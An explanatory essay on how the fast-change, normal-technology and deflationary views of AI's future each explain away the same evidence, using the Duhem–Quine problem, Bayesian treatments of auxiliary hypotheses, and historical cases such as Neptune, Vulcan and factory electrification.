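# How rival views of AI's future explain away the same evidence

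## Competing views of AI's future and the assumptions that tie them to evidence

Forecasters disagree by decades about when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform society. Some expect this within a few years, while others expect it to take about as long as electrification did. A third group doubts that present systems can do most of what their results suggest. All three work largely from the same public evidence: scores on standard tests (benchmarks), company accounts, employment figures and laboratory announcements. More evidence has not brought them closer. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) found that each side in the debate over how quickly people were adopting AI grew more certain of its own interpretation as the data came in.

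The same thing is happening in late 2026. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that, working with Anthropic's model Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with proof-checking software the next day (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Meanwhile the economy looks ordinary. The journalist Derek Thompson pointed to average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate, according to a May 2026 summary in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*.

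Few people on any side dispute these facts, but the sides interpret them in opposite ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, took the proof as a warning sign that people had identified in advance. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Someone who reasons this way can treat the quiet economy as temporary. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that it would matter much outside mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept both the proof and the quiet economy, since they expect economic effects to trail far behind even rapid technical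 progress.

Each reading of the evidence relies on a core claim, the central thesis that a view's holders defend. A core claim yields observable predictions only when combined with auxiliary hypotheses, which are further assumptions about, for example, how fast firms adopt software or what a test really measures.

### The fast-change view

People who hold the fast-change view expect AI to transform the world within years, usually because they think it will speed up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this view, a scenario called *AI 2027*, with Lifland, Larsen and two other co-authors in April 2025. *AI 2027* predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

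*AI 2027* describes a feedback loop in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to help build the next. It measures the effect with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The figure accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run, but it excludes gains from using more computing power, which *AI 2027* estimates at about half of current progress. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, reaches 3 in January 2027, and climbs steeply once AI can do the whole job of a research engineer. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland estimated that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, would arrive about a year after automated coding.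 *AI 2027* also allows for limits to the loop, since a hundredfold multiplier would bring research up against diminishing returns a hundred times sooner.

In a note added to AI 2027 in November 2025, the team explained that the year in the title had been its single most likely year for AI that matches humans across the board, not the core claim, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. The team also thought that AI could plausibly progress up to five times slower or faster between doing most of a research engineer's job and surpassing all humans. Lifland said the team tried to get the most important points right and then committed to specifics, some of which it thought unlikely. For example, the particular goals it gave its AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being correct.

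The forecast dates have kept changing since. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A later update shortened the timelines slightly again. The core claim, that AI can speed up AI research enough to transform the world within years, has not changed.

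*AI 2027* bases its predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly on auxiliary hypotheses. It extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. It assumes that investors will keep funding AI, with global capital expenditure at $1 trillion by late 2026, and that the leading company will use its best models for AI research before anything else. It also assumes a fair number of obstacles to adoption outside the laboratories. In its scenario, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) are unreliable in 2025 and struggle to gain wide use, and bureaucracy slows the US Department of Defense when it tries to use them. By late 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others. A quiet labour market at the end of 2026 is therefore not strong evidence against *AI 2027*, because the scenario includes the kind of slow adoption that its critics rely on.

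### The normal-technology view

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gave the rival position its name. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay two weeks after *AI 2027*, by coincidence. The normal-technology view is that AI will matter as much as electricity did but will take decades to change society, however fast its capabilities improve. The essay bases this view on a chain of steps in which researchers invent methods, developers turn them into products, and people and firms start to use the products and eventually change their organisations, their habits and sometimes the law to suit. Each step can go only so fast. Most of the decades are taken up by diffusion, the process by which people and organisations adopt a technology and rearrange their work around it.

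The favourite precedent is the electrification of factories. In the conference address *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) recalled that factory owners first tried to replace the steam engine with electric power, which did not work. The benefit came when they rebuilt the factory around the assembly line, with power wherever a machine needed it, and that took 40 years.

The core claim of the normal-technology view is its causal account, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly say does not include any particular impact. In their guide, they told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 not to move towards the view for that reason. A breakthrough the next day should not move anyone away from it either, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They granted that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological", and they called it a very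 weak claim. A claim this weak gives little guidance about any one year. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025.

Even that requires several further assumptions, which Steve Newman separated in *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the normal-technology forecast. The first is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. The second is that progress in many fields has to wait for feedback from actual use, as it did with self-driving cars. The third is that firms will adopt AI no faster than they adopted earlier technologies. The fourth is that human performance in important tasks such as forecasting elections is already near the limit of what is possible, so superhuman ability will matter little there. The fifth is that people will choose to keep AI under supervision.

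Each of these can fail separately, and Newman suggested how someone who expects fast change might reply. AI may be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, whereas people had to redesign work around older machines. A few firms or countries that ignore the usual caution could outcompete the rest. Even AI with only human-level ability might achieve a great deal if companies could run huge numbers of copies very fast. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, presented the *AI 2027* team's own case and disputed six theses, the first of which was slow diffusion. By then, however, the two teams were drafting a joint statement of what they agreed on.

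The assumption about supervision is unusual because Narayanan and Kapoor offer normality as a description, a prediction and a prescription. If companies ignore their advice and hand control to AI, the prediction fails, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still maintain that their account of cause and effect was sound.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, does seem to bear on the core claim. In the main text of the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor applied their thesis even to this case, arguing that the important limits lie outside the AI, such as regulation and institutions that are slow to change. In a footnote, they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. That position is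 narrower than "whatever the pace", and it gives opponents a specific condition to argue about.

### The deflationary view and its neighbour

On the deflationary view, current AI is much less capable or general than its results suggest. Marcus makes the clearest case for this view. He wrote that the Riemann proof needed a gifted mathematician's guidance and a kind of software that exists for mathematics but for hardly any other field. He compared the proof with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and changed little outside chess. He also wrote that current AI is not trustworthy enough for many applications or profitable enough to justify the investment in it.

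The core claim is about what the systems are. Predictions about the next year or two need further assumptions, for instance that success where a computer can check the answer will not carry over to medicine or business, or that investors will lose patience once revenue falls short. The facts that would test such assumptions are often not public. In October 2026 OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) allowed that the system might be a legitimate step towards human-level general intelligence, or might be a clever use of proof-checking software with no generality. He argued that nobody outside the company could tell which without knowing the procedure or the failure rate.

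Readers often group Narayanan and Kapoor with Marcus, partly because the pair made their names with the 2024 bestseller *AI Snake Oil* and, as Watters (2026) noted in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, presented the normal-technology essay as its follow-up. They reject the label. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told his conference audience in 2026, and in the guide the pair placed their expectations about jobs towards the aggressive end of the range among economists. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also drew a chart that helps explain the confusion. It plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. They put themselves high on both. Marcus would presumably sit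 much lower on the first, at least for current systems.

The two camps also share auxiliary hypotheses, which is the other source of confusion. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues asked how much human help had gone into the run and whether the agents had copied public code. Marcus could have asked the same, but the answer matters more to his position. If agents can build new and complex software cheaply and unaided, that would seriously undermine the deflationary core claim, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that organisations still have to learn what to do with it.

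### Why a core claim predicts little by itself

The fast-change view implies that companies will employ fewer software engineers a year from now only if one also assumes that coding agents will work without close supervision, that ordinary firms will use them within the year, and that cheaper software will not create enough new demand to keep the engineers busy. Without the last assumption, employment could rise until AI research takes off. *AI 2027* describes a late-2026 job market that is in turmoil for junior software engineers but very good for people who can manage teams of AIs, so total employment could rise or fall.

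Narayanan added different assumptions to explain why software employment had not fallen. Writing code was perhaps a third of the job to begin with, and faster coding does not reduce the work of deciding what to build or taking responsibility for what is released. Demand for software also grows as its price drops. If demand stopped growing, employment could fall in this one trade without contradicting the core claim, because the wider reorganisation of work could still be decades away. On the deflationary view, agents are too unreliable to replace anyone, so employment should stay steady unless managers believe the advertising and lay people off anyway.

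Given suitable assumptions, all three core claims fit either outcome. The employment figure tests a core claim and its assumptions together, so a wrong forecast does not show whether the claim or an assumption was false.

The assumptions that people reach for most often, when the evidence surprises them, are these:

| Surprise | Explanation | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| AI grows more capable, but GDP and employment hardly change | Diffusion is slow | Normal-technology view; fast-change view, for the period before AI research takes off |
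| A model does worse than expected in a test or at work | Poor elicitation: users have not got the model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, further training or more computation | Mainly the fast-change view |
| Companies spend enormous sums on data centres before the profits arrive | Insiders can see what is coming | Fast-change view |
| The same spending | Investors have inflated a bubble | Deflationary view |
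| Benchmark scores climb faster than usefulness | Contamination (test questions or answers in the training data), or developers who train for the test | Deflationary and normal-technology views |
| Systems that can do hard tasks change little in practice | Low reliability: they do not succeed consistently | All three |
| AI solves a famous problem | Human help, an unusually suitable domain, or hype | Deflationary view; the normal-technology view in part |
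| A forecast year comes close without the forecast event | The year was one guess within a wide range | Fast-change view |

Narayanan and Kapoor reported that, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They took this as evidence of slow diffusion. Someone who expects fast change could cite the same figure to argue that most people's disappointments with AI came from its weaker versions.

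More of the rival views cite AI's unreliability than any other evidence. *AI 2027* predicted that the agents of 2025 would be unreliable, Marcus still gave unreliability as a reason for doubt in November 2026, and Narayanan has measured it and hopes AI will become more reliable. They disagree about how long the problem will last, so how quickly AI becomes reliable would distinguish their views better than its unreliability today does.

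## How a failed prediction divides blame between a theory and its assumptions

In 1894 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist can never test a hypothesis by itself. The claim was new at the time, according to *Holism a century ago* (Brenner, 1990), and English readers know it from *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1954). To get a prediction, the physicist has to combine the hypothesis with many others, including theories about how the measuring instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of these hypotheses is false, but the experiment alone does not show which.

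One of Duhem's examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with some assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, the theory implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that light is slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the experiment, seems to have thought that this result permanently ruled out projectiles. Duhem thought it had refuted only Newton's system as a whole, not the projectiles in particular, and that physicists could have built a new system around projectiles that agreed with Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the effort.

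Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the cause of an illness from symptoms all over the body. A physicist cannot take a theory apart and examine the pieces one by one, as a watchmaker can with a stopped watch.

Duhem wrote that logic does not settle which hypothesis to give up, but that "good sense" eventually does. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory of light for years by adding corrections and extra hypotheses, while Augustin Fresnel kept producing experiments that favoured the wave theory. Biot gave up after Foucault's result. Logic did not force him to, but Duhem thought that holding out any longer would have been unreasonable. He admitted that good sense is vague, that both camps in such a quarrel claim to have it, and that vanity makes people too lenient towards their own system and too severe towards other people's.

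The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Quine held that experience tests our beliefs together, "as a corporate body", so people can keep any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs. In an extreme case they can dismiss an observation as a hallucination or revise the laws of logic. He also concluded that no statement is safe from revision. The philosopher Gillies treats Duhem's and Quine's claims as two separate theses, but most writers now speak of one Duhem–Quine problem, that of deciding which of the hypotheses behind a failed prediction to reject.

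Even if someone can always save a theory by changing other beliefs, as Quine argued, the changes may be absurd. A sensible replacement for the failed assumption may not exist, so someone who wants to blame an assumption still has to name a better one.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Sometimes the replacement assumption turns out to be true. For decades after the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers could not make its orbit fit Newton's theory of gravitation. Their calculations also assumed that no unknown body was pulling on the planet. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently kept the theory and gave up that assumption. On 31 August 1846 Le Verrier told the French Academy where a new planet should be, and he also wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. By the American Physical Society's account, Galle looked on the night of 23 September and found Neptune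 within an hour, less than one degree from the predicted position. He and his assistant, Heinrich d'Arrest, had better star maps than the British, according to Scientific American, and recognised the planet because the map showed no star there.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury, whose orbit slowly turns around the Sun slightly faster than Newton's theory and the known planets could explain. He suggested, among other possibilities, that another planet or a group of smaller bodies was circling closer to the Sun. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan. Several reported seeing it, and Le Verrier believed in it until he died. Eventually Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the extra motion without another planet, which showed that the fault this time was in Newton's theory.

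In *How to never be wrong*, the psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018) uses the two planets to show how hard it is to tell a good rescue from a bad one. Both were ad hoc when Le Verrier proposed them, because he adopted each to remove a conflict with the evidence and neither had independent support. If anything, Vulcan looked safer, because the same method had already worked for Neptune. Observation gave Neptune independent support within a month, but Vulcan still had none that lasted more than fifty years after Le Verrier proposed it, when Einstein published his theory.

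### How much blame the core claim should take

Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, hope to replace Duhem's good sense with a calculation. The philosopher Michael Strevens derived a particularly simple one in *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001). Let h be the core claim, a the auxiliary hypothesis and d the surprising observation. P(h) is the prior probability of the core claim, meaning how likely someone thinks it is before seeing d. P(a|h) is how likely that person thinks the auxiliary is if the core claim is true. The goal is to find P(h|d), the probability the person should give the core claim after seeing d.

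Strevens assumes that d rules out h and a being true together and has no other bearing on h. Learning d then amounts to learning that h and a are not both true:

P(h|d) = P(h | not both h and a)

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the probability that h is true and a false, divided by the probability that they are not both true:

P(h|d) = P(h and not a) / (1 − P(h and a))

P(h and a) equals P(a|h)P(h), and P(h and not a) equals P(h)(1 − P(a|h)). Substituting these gives Strevens's formula:

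P(h|d) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h))

Suppose h is "AI can already do much office work" and a is "such ability shows in productivity figures within two years". Someone is initially 70% sure of h and 90% sure of a. Two years pass and nobody can see an effect in the figures (d). Of 100 equally likely ways the world might be, AI can do the work in 70, and in 63 of those the figures would have shown it by now. The missing effect eliminates those 63. AI can do the work in only 7 of the remaining 37, so the probability of h falls to 7/37, or about 19%.

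The result is very different for people who were less sure of the auxiliary, *a*. The last column in the table below assumes they thought *a* was equally likely whether or not *h* was true.

| Confidence in a, before | Confidence in h, before | Confidence in h, after | Confidence in a, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

All three people began with the same opinion of AI and saw the same figures, but they should end up with different opinions because they had expected different things of the figures. Doubt about an auxiliary hypothesis protects a core claim only if the person had that doubt before the surprise. Someone who never thought two years would be enough has little reason to change their mind about AI. But someone who was 90% sure of a cannot avoid the fall to 0.19 by saying afterwards that firms always take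 a long time to change. The surprise does justify a little more doubt about a, lowering their confidence in it from 0.9 to 0.73, but the calculation already includes this. If they claim that their confidence in the core claim should be 0.65, they are pretending that their confidence in a started at 0.2.

Later evidence about the auxiliary can change how much the failed prediction counts against the theory. Suppose a survey then found that hardly any firms had reorganised their work to use AI, so that a was false. The missing effect would no longer count against h, and the probability of h would go back to 0.7. This assumes that firms were slow for reasons unrelated to how well the AI worked. If they had tried it and found that it did not work, the survey would count against h too. Similarly, once Galle had observed the planet that was pulling on Uranus, the odd orbit was no longer a reason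 to doubt Newton's theory.

### The Bayes factor

A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is on one view than on another, and it makes the strength of evidence easier to compare across cases. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, gives the example of a tuberculosis test that is positive for 997 of 1,000 people who have the disease and for 2 of 1,000 who do not. A positive result is therefore about 500 times more probable if the patient has tuberculosis. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this factor gives the odds after it. Sober calls the factor a likelihood ratio, which is the same thing when each view gives the evidence a definite probability.

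In the office-work example, the missing effect has a probability of 1 if h is false and 1 − P(a|h) if h is true. The Bayes factor against h is therefore 10 to 1 for someone who was 90% sure of the auxiliary, 2 to 1 for someone who was 50% sure, and only 1.25 to 1 for someone who was 20% sure.

The factor does not depend on how strongly anyone believed h to begin with. Suppose two people are both 90% sure of a, but one gives h a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.5. The missing effect should lower the first probability to 0.66 and the second to 0.09. Both people have changed their minds in the right direction, and their odds on h have fallen by the same factor, yet they are further apart than before. Two people can therefore disagree more after seeing the same data without either of them reasoning badly.

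### Objections to the calculation

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's idealisation is much stronger than it looks. The formula holds only if the surprising observation is equally probable in all the cases it does not rule out. That is roughly true in the office-work example. One would expect no effect on productivity so far if AI cannot do the work, or if its abilities take longer than two years to show.

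A failed prediction can count heavily against an assumption and barely at all against the theory, as a famous case about the Moon shows. Astronomers found that the Moon's acceleration differed from the value calculated from Newton's theory. The calculation assumed that friction from the tides was too weak to matter. *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo, 1996) works through Jon Dorling's 1979 analysis of the case in detail. Dorling imagined a scientist who gave the theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about tides 0.6. He supposed that the observed value was fifty times more probable if the tides did matter than if they did not and Newton was wrong. On these numbers, the probability of the theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

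With the same starting probabilities, Strevens's formula gives 0.78 for the theory and 0.13 for the assumption. It also puts most of the blame on the assumption, but it leaves out the support the theory gains because no rival made the observed value likely.

Strevens defends the formula by arguing that it isolates the part of the evidence's effect that comes from refuting h and a together, which he takes to be the subject of the Duhem–Quine problem. Any other effect of the evidence on h needs a separate calculation. Like Strevens, Gershman, who uses the formula throughout, allows for such cases, and he thinks they are probably rare. Judging by the Moon example, they may be less rare when the observation is a precise number. For a vague observation such as "no visible effect", the formula should be a fair approximation.

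Deborah Mayo's objection would apply even if the arithmetic were perfect. If we swap the starting probabilities in Dorling's example, so that the assumption about tides starts at 0.9 and Newton's theory at 0.6, the same calculation puts the blame on Newton's theory. The Duhem–Quine problem then becomes the problem of which starting probabilities are correct. Sober makes the same complaint. If the probabilities are only someone's personal degrees of belief, the calculation gives nobody else a reason to assign the blame in the same way.

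According to Mayo, scientists test the auxiliary assumption separately, with a test that would probably have exposed an error if there had been one. In 1919, expeditions photographed stars during a solar eclipse to see whether the Sun bent their light as much as Einstein predicted. One set of results disagreed with the prediction, and Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. Everyone knew that Eddington believed in Einstein's theory, which only made supporters of Newton examine his claim about the mirror more closely. The argument that mattered was a technical analysis of the data that showed the mirror was at fault.

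Gershman describes a simpler case from the 1920s, when Ernest Rutherford's laboratory and Hans Pettersson's disagreed about whether certain materials gave off charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Pettersson's assistants reported seeing tiny flashes on a screen, which would indicate particles, and Rutherford's assistants did not. James Chadwick, a colleague of Rutherford's, showed that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been there. People could accept that the assistants were unreliable without taking a view on the physics.

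Mayo's approach also allows people to leave the question open. If nobody has severely tested the assumption about tides, the Moon's odd motion is not a good reason to reject Newton's theory, but it is not yet a good reason to reject the assumption either. Dorling's figure of 0.003 makes it look as if someone had shown that tides were responsible, when people could justifiably say only that nobody had ruled them out. Much of the argument about AI is open in the same way, and both sides could say so more often.

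*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that followers of Karl Popper, who thought that science advances by trying to refute its theories, can deal with Duhem's problem as well as Bayesians can, because auxiliary hypotheses can pass or fail tests of their own. A Bayesian can accept most of this, since a separate test or a long track record is a better basis for P(a|h) than opinion. Assumptions about AI in the next few years often have neither, so the numbers put into the formula are guesses. The formula is then mostly useful for checking whether people's beliefs after a surprise are consistent with what they claimed to believe before it.

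Sober's own contribution suggests another way around the problem. Suppose the clinic has two makes of tuberculosis test and has lost track of which it used. With one make, a positive result is about 500 times more probable if the patient has tuberculosis, and with the other about 200 times. Either way, a positive result is strong evidence that the patient has tuberculosis. It is very weak evidence about which make the clinic used, and which make it favours depends on whether the patient is ill. So an observation can be a strong test of one hypothesis in a group and a very weak test of another, contrary to the strongest versions of Quine's view. The equivalent for AI would be an observation that bears on the core claim whichever auxiliary is right. Giving an AI system a thousand ordinary office tasks and grading the results would test h better than national productivity figures do, because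 the grades do not depend on how fast firms adopt AI.

### When it is rational to resist the evidence

Gershman argues that explaining away unwelcome evidence can be a result of sound reasoning, although psychologists usually treat it as a flaw, often a result of wanting to believe something. This happens when a person starts with strong confidence in the core claim and seriously considers only a few alternative auxiliary assumptions, each of which would make the surprising observation almost certain. Under Bayes's rule, most of the blame then falls on the original auxiliary assumption.

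In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that executions deter crime and the other finding that they do not. Both groups came away more convinced of what they already believed about deterrence. Many psychologists considered this plainly irrational, but Jern and colleagues showed in 2014 that perfectly Bayesian readers could do the same if they suspected that researchers distort their findings. Such readers would treat a study that contradicts a firm belief mostly as evidence that the researcher is biased. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that new data on AI adoption made both sides surer of themselves, which could have happened in a similar way.

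Some evidence suggests that people adjust blame sensibly. In a 2018 experiment by Dorfman and colleagues, including Gershman, participants looked for gold by choosing between two mines, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold or worthless rocks. Some participants learned that a tycoon would sometimes secretly put gold in the mine, and others learned that a bandit would sometimes replace what was there with rocks. Any rocks found in the tycoon's case must have come from the mine, but in the bandit's case the bandit may have put them there. Participants did learn more from bad outcomes in the tycoon's case than in the bandit's, although they leaned towards optimism across both cases.

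Gershman claims only that a rational person could resist evidence in this way. Whether real people do so for rational reasons is unresolved, because nobody has systematically measured their starting beliefs independently and compared the results with Bayes's rule. His account also covers conspiracy theorists, who support one shaky assumption with another until they have an answer to everything. A person whose starting probabilities are bad enough can therefore update without error and still be badly wrong.

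He concludes that attacking someone's central belief directly will rarely persuade them, because they can protect it by adjusting their other assumptions. It is better to challenge those assumptions one at a time. For arguments about AI, that means spending less time on whether AI will transform the world and more on, say, how long a typical insurer takes to change the way it handles claims.

### Popper, Lakatos and four tests

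To rule out bad rescues from the start, Popper accepted a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it made the theory easier to refute. His standard example of a bad one was a defence of the ether, the medium through which most late nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. After an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley appeared to contradict this belief, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the right size to produce the result. Popper complained, in words that Gershman quotes, that their proposal "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment".

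The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this too strict, because good theories often conflict with some of the evidence for a long time. He proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Each programme has a hard core, much like a core claim, that its supporters refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they change as needed. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain facts that other people have already found. Proposing Neptune was about as progressive as a change can be by this standard. Proposing Vulcan also led to a new prediction, but it failed.

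Mayo points out a weakness in Lakatos's standard. Lakatos himself conceded that people can defend any hard core "progressively". A defender with enough imagination can usually find some new prediction to attach to an excuse. The standard also works best in hindsight. Astronomers applying it in 1870 would not have known to stop looking for Vulcan.

No one of these ideas is sufficient alone, but together they suggest four questions to ask when someone explains away a surprise about AI:

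1. Did the person, or others with the same view, hold the assumption before the surprise?
2. Can people check the assumption without first agreeing about the core claim?
3. Does the assumption predict anything new, beyond the surprise that it explains?
4. Does it set a limit on what it can excuse?

The question about timing comes from Strevens's formula, and dated publications make it fairly easy to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow diffusion in April 2025, and *AI 2027* described obstacles to adoption the same month, so both views can cite slow adoption to explain the quiet economy of 2026. A forecaster who promised a productivity boom by 2026 would have to admit a mistake before using the same explanation. An assumption that nobody stated in advance deserves very little weight if nobody can check it, but good independent evidence can still support it, as the discovery of Neptune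 supported the unseen planet that astronomers had proposed to reconcile Uranus's orbit with Newton's theory. This is why Mayo's demand for separate checks matters so much.

New predictions matter most when checks are slow or expensive. For example, if firms are slow to benefit from AI because they need to reorganise, firms that have reorganised should do better than similar firms that have not. Someone who only wanted an excuse would have no reason to look for that difference.

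Vulcan does quite well on these questions. Neptune's discovery had given astronomers good reason to expect unseen planets, anyone with a telescope could look for this one, and its existence would have been a new fact. It was weakest on limits, because Le Verrier allowed that there might be a group of small bodies instead of a planet, which made a failed search less damaging. Vulcan did not exist, so an explanation can do well on these questions and still be false. Doing well is a reason to take the explanation seriously and investigate whether it is true.

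People tend to neglect the question about limits, perhaps because they don't see that a vague excuse reduces the support a theory can gain from success. Suppose that productivity figures have a one-in-ten chance of rising visibly for reasons unrelated to AI. If the figures do rise, someone who was 90% sure that AI's abilities would show within two years should count the rise as about nine times more probable if AI can do much office work than if it can't. Someone who was only 20% sure should count it as slightly less than three times more probable. The cautious person's view lost little support when the figures were flat, so it can't gain much when they rise. Using several such assumptions at once reduces the gain further. "Adoption will be slow" could excuse twenty flat years as easily as two. A limit is set by a more specific assumption, such as "Most large firms will have reorganised around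 AI within ten years of getting reliable tools", and someone who writes that down in 2026 can be wrong about it by a definite date.

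## Slow adoption as the reason economic effects are small

At the start of 2026 ChatGPT was three years old, and AI models had improved enormously since its release. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than 90% reported no effect of AI on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on sales per employee.

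The usual explanation for AI's small economic effects is that people and organisations take years to put a new technology to use. There are good historical precedents for this, and surveys of firms support part of it. How much it can explain depends on which delays people mean and how long they expect them to last.

### From invention to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every stage from invention to social change can be slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they distinguish the time individuals need to learn a product from the time organisations and laws need to change. The second is harder to predict because many people have to agree.

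Their best-known statistic, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used a reasoning model on any given day, mostly reflects a delay at the product stage. Users had to pick the model from a menu, and few did. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which switches to slower reasoning automatically. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon reported that daily use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers (quoted in Willison 2025). The original figure therefore seems to have described free users only. The change also removed much of a year-long delay almost at once. Because the software now makes the choice, the share of people using reasoning models is no longer good evidence of what users have learned.

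Learning to use AI well takes longer than starting to use it. According to OpenAI figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*, people who have used ChatGPT for six months send 50% more messages a day than they did at first and use it for twice as many kinds of work. If those figures exclude people who stopped using ChatGPT, they overstate how much a typical user learns.

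Reorganisation can take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from not modernising is obvious. They also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast. The slow parts are often slow because of regulation or other outside constraints.

They also give a reason for small effects that has little to do with delay. In highly competitive fields such as law and scientific research, faster work may just escalate the competition. Two law firms that can both draft more quickly may send each other longer documents. Gains lost this way will not turn up later, so this argument implies that the effects in those fields will stay small.

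### Dynamos, computers and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists called this the Solow paradox. Three years later the economic historian Paul David answered it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* by comparing computers with electric power.

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still made up less than 5% of the power capacity driving machinery in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. The economist Paul David thought the delay was mostly sensible. A factory owner with a working steam engine had little reason to scrap it, and the large savings came only from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the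 work and stop one without stopping the rest. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of these motors.

Computers followed a similar course. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, about fifteen years after businesses began buying personal computers in large numbers, and it stayed high for about a decade.

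These are good precedents, but people picked them because the economic gains eventually came. Historians write fewer papers about machines that never produced such gains. The 1899 statistics for electric motors would have looked much the same if motors had later disappointed.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a firm adopting a general-purpose technology also has to invest in training, new procedures and reorganisation. They argue that national accounts count the hours people spend on this investment but mostly miss the investment itself.

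When a firm invests in a new way of working, measured productivity first understates the gains and then overstates them, so a graph of the error looks like a J. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. One year, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign how the firm handles orders. The firm sells 90 units, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The new system, worth perhaps ten units, is not counted in the statistics. The next year all 100 return to their usual work, and the new system lets each produce 1.2 units. Measured output rises from 90 to 120, an increase of a third, when the true improvement is 20%. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson corrected the American figures for unmeasured investment connected with computers and software, their estimate of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

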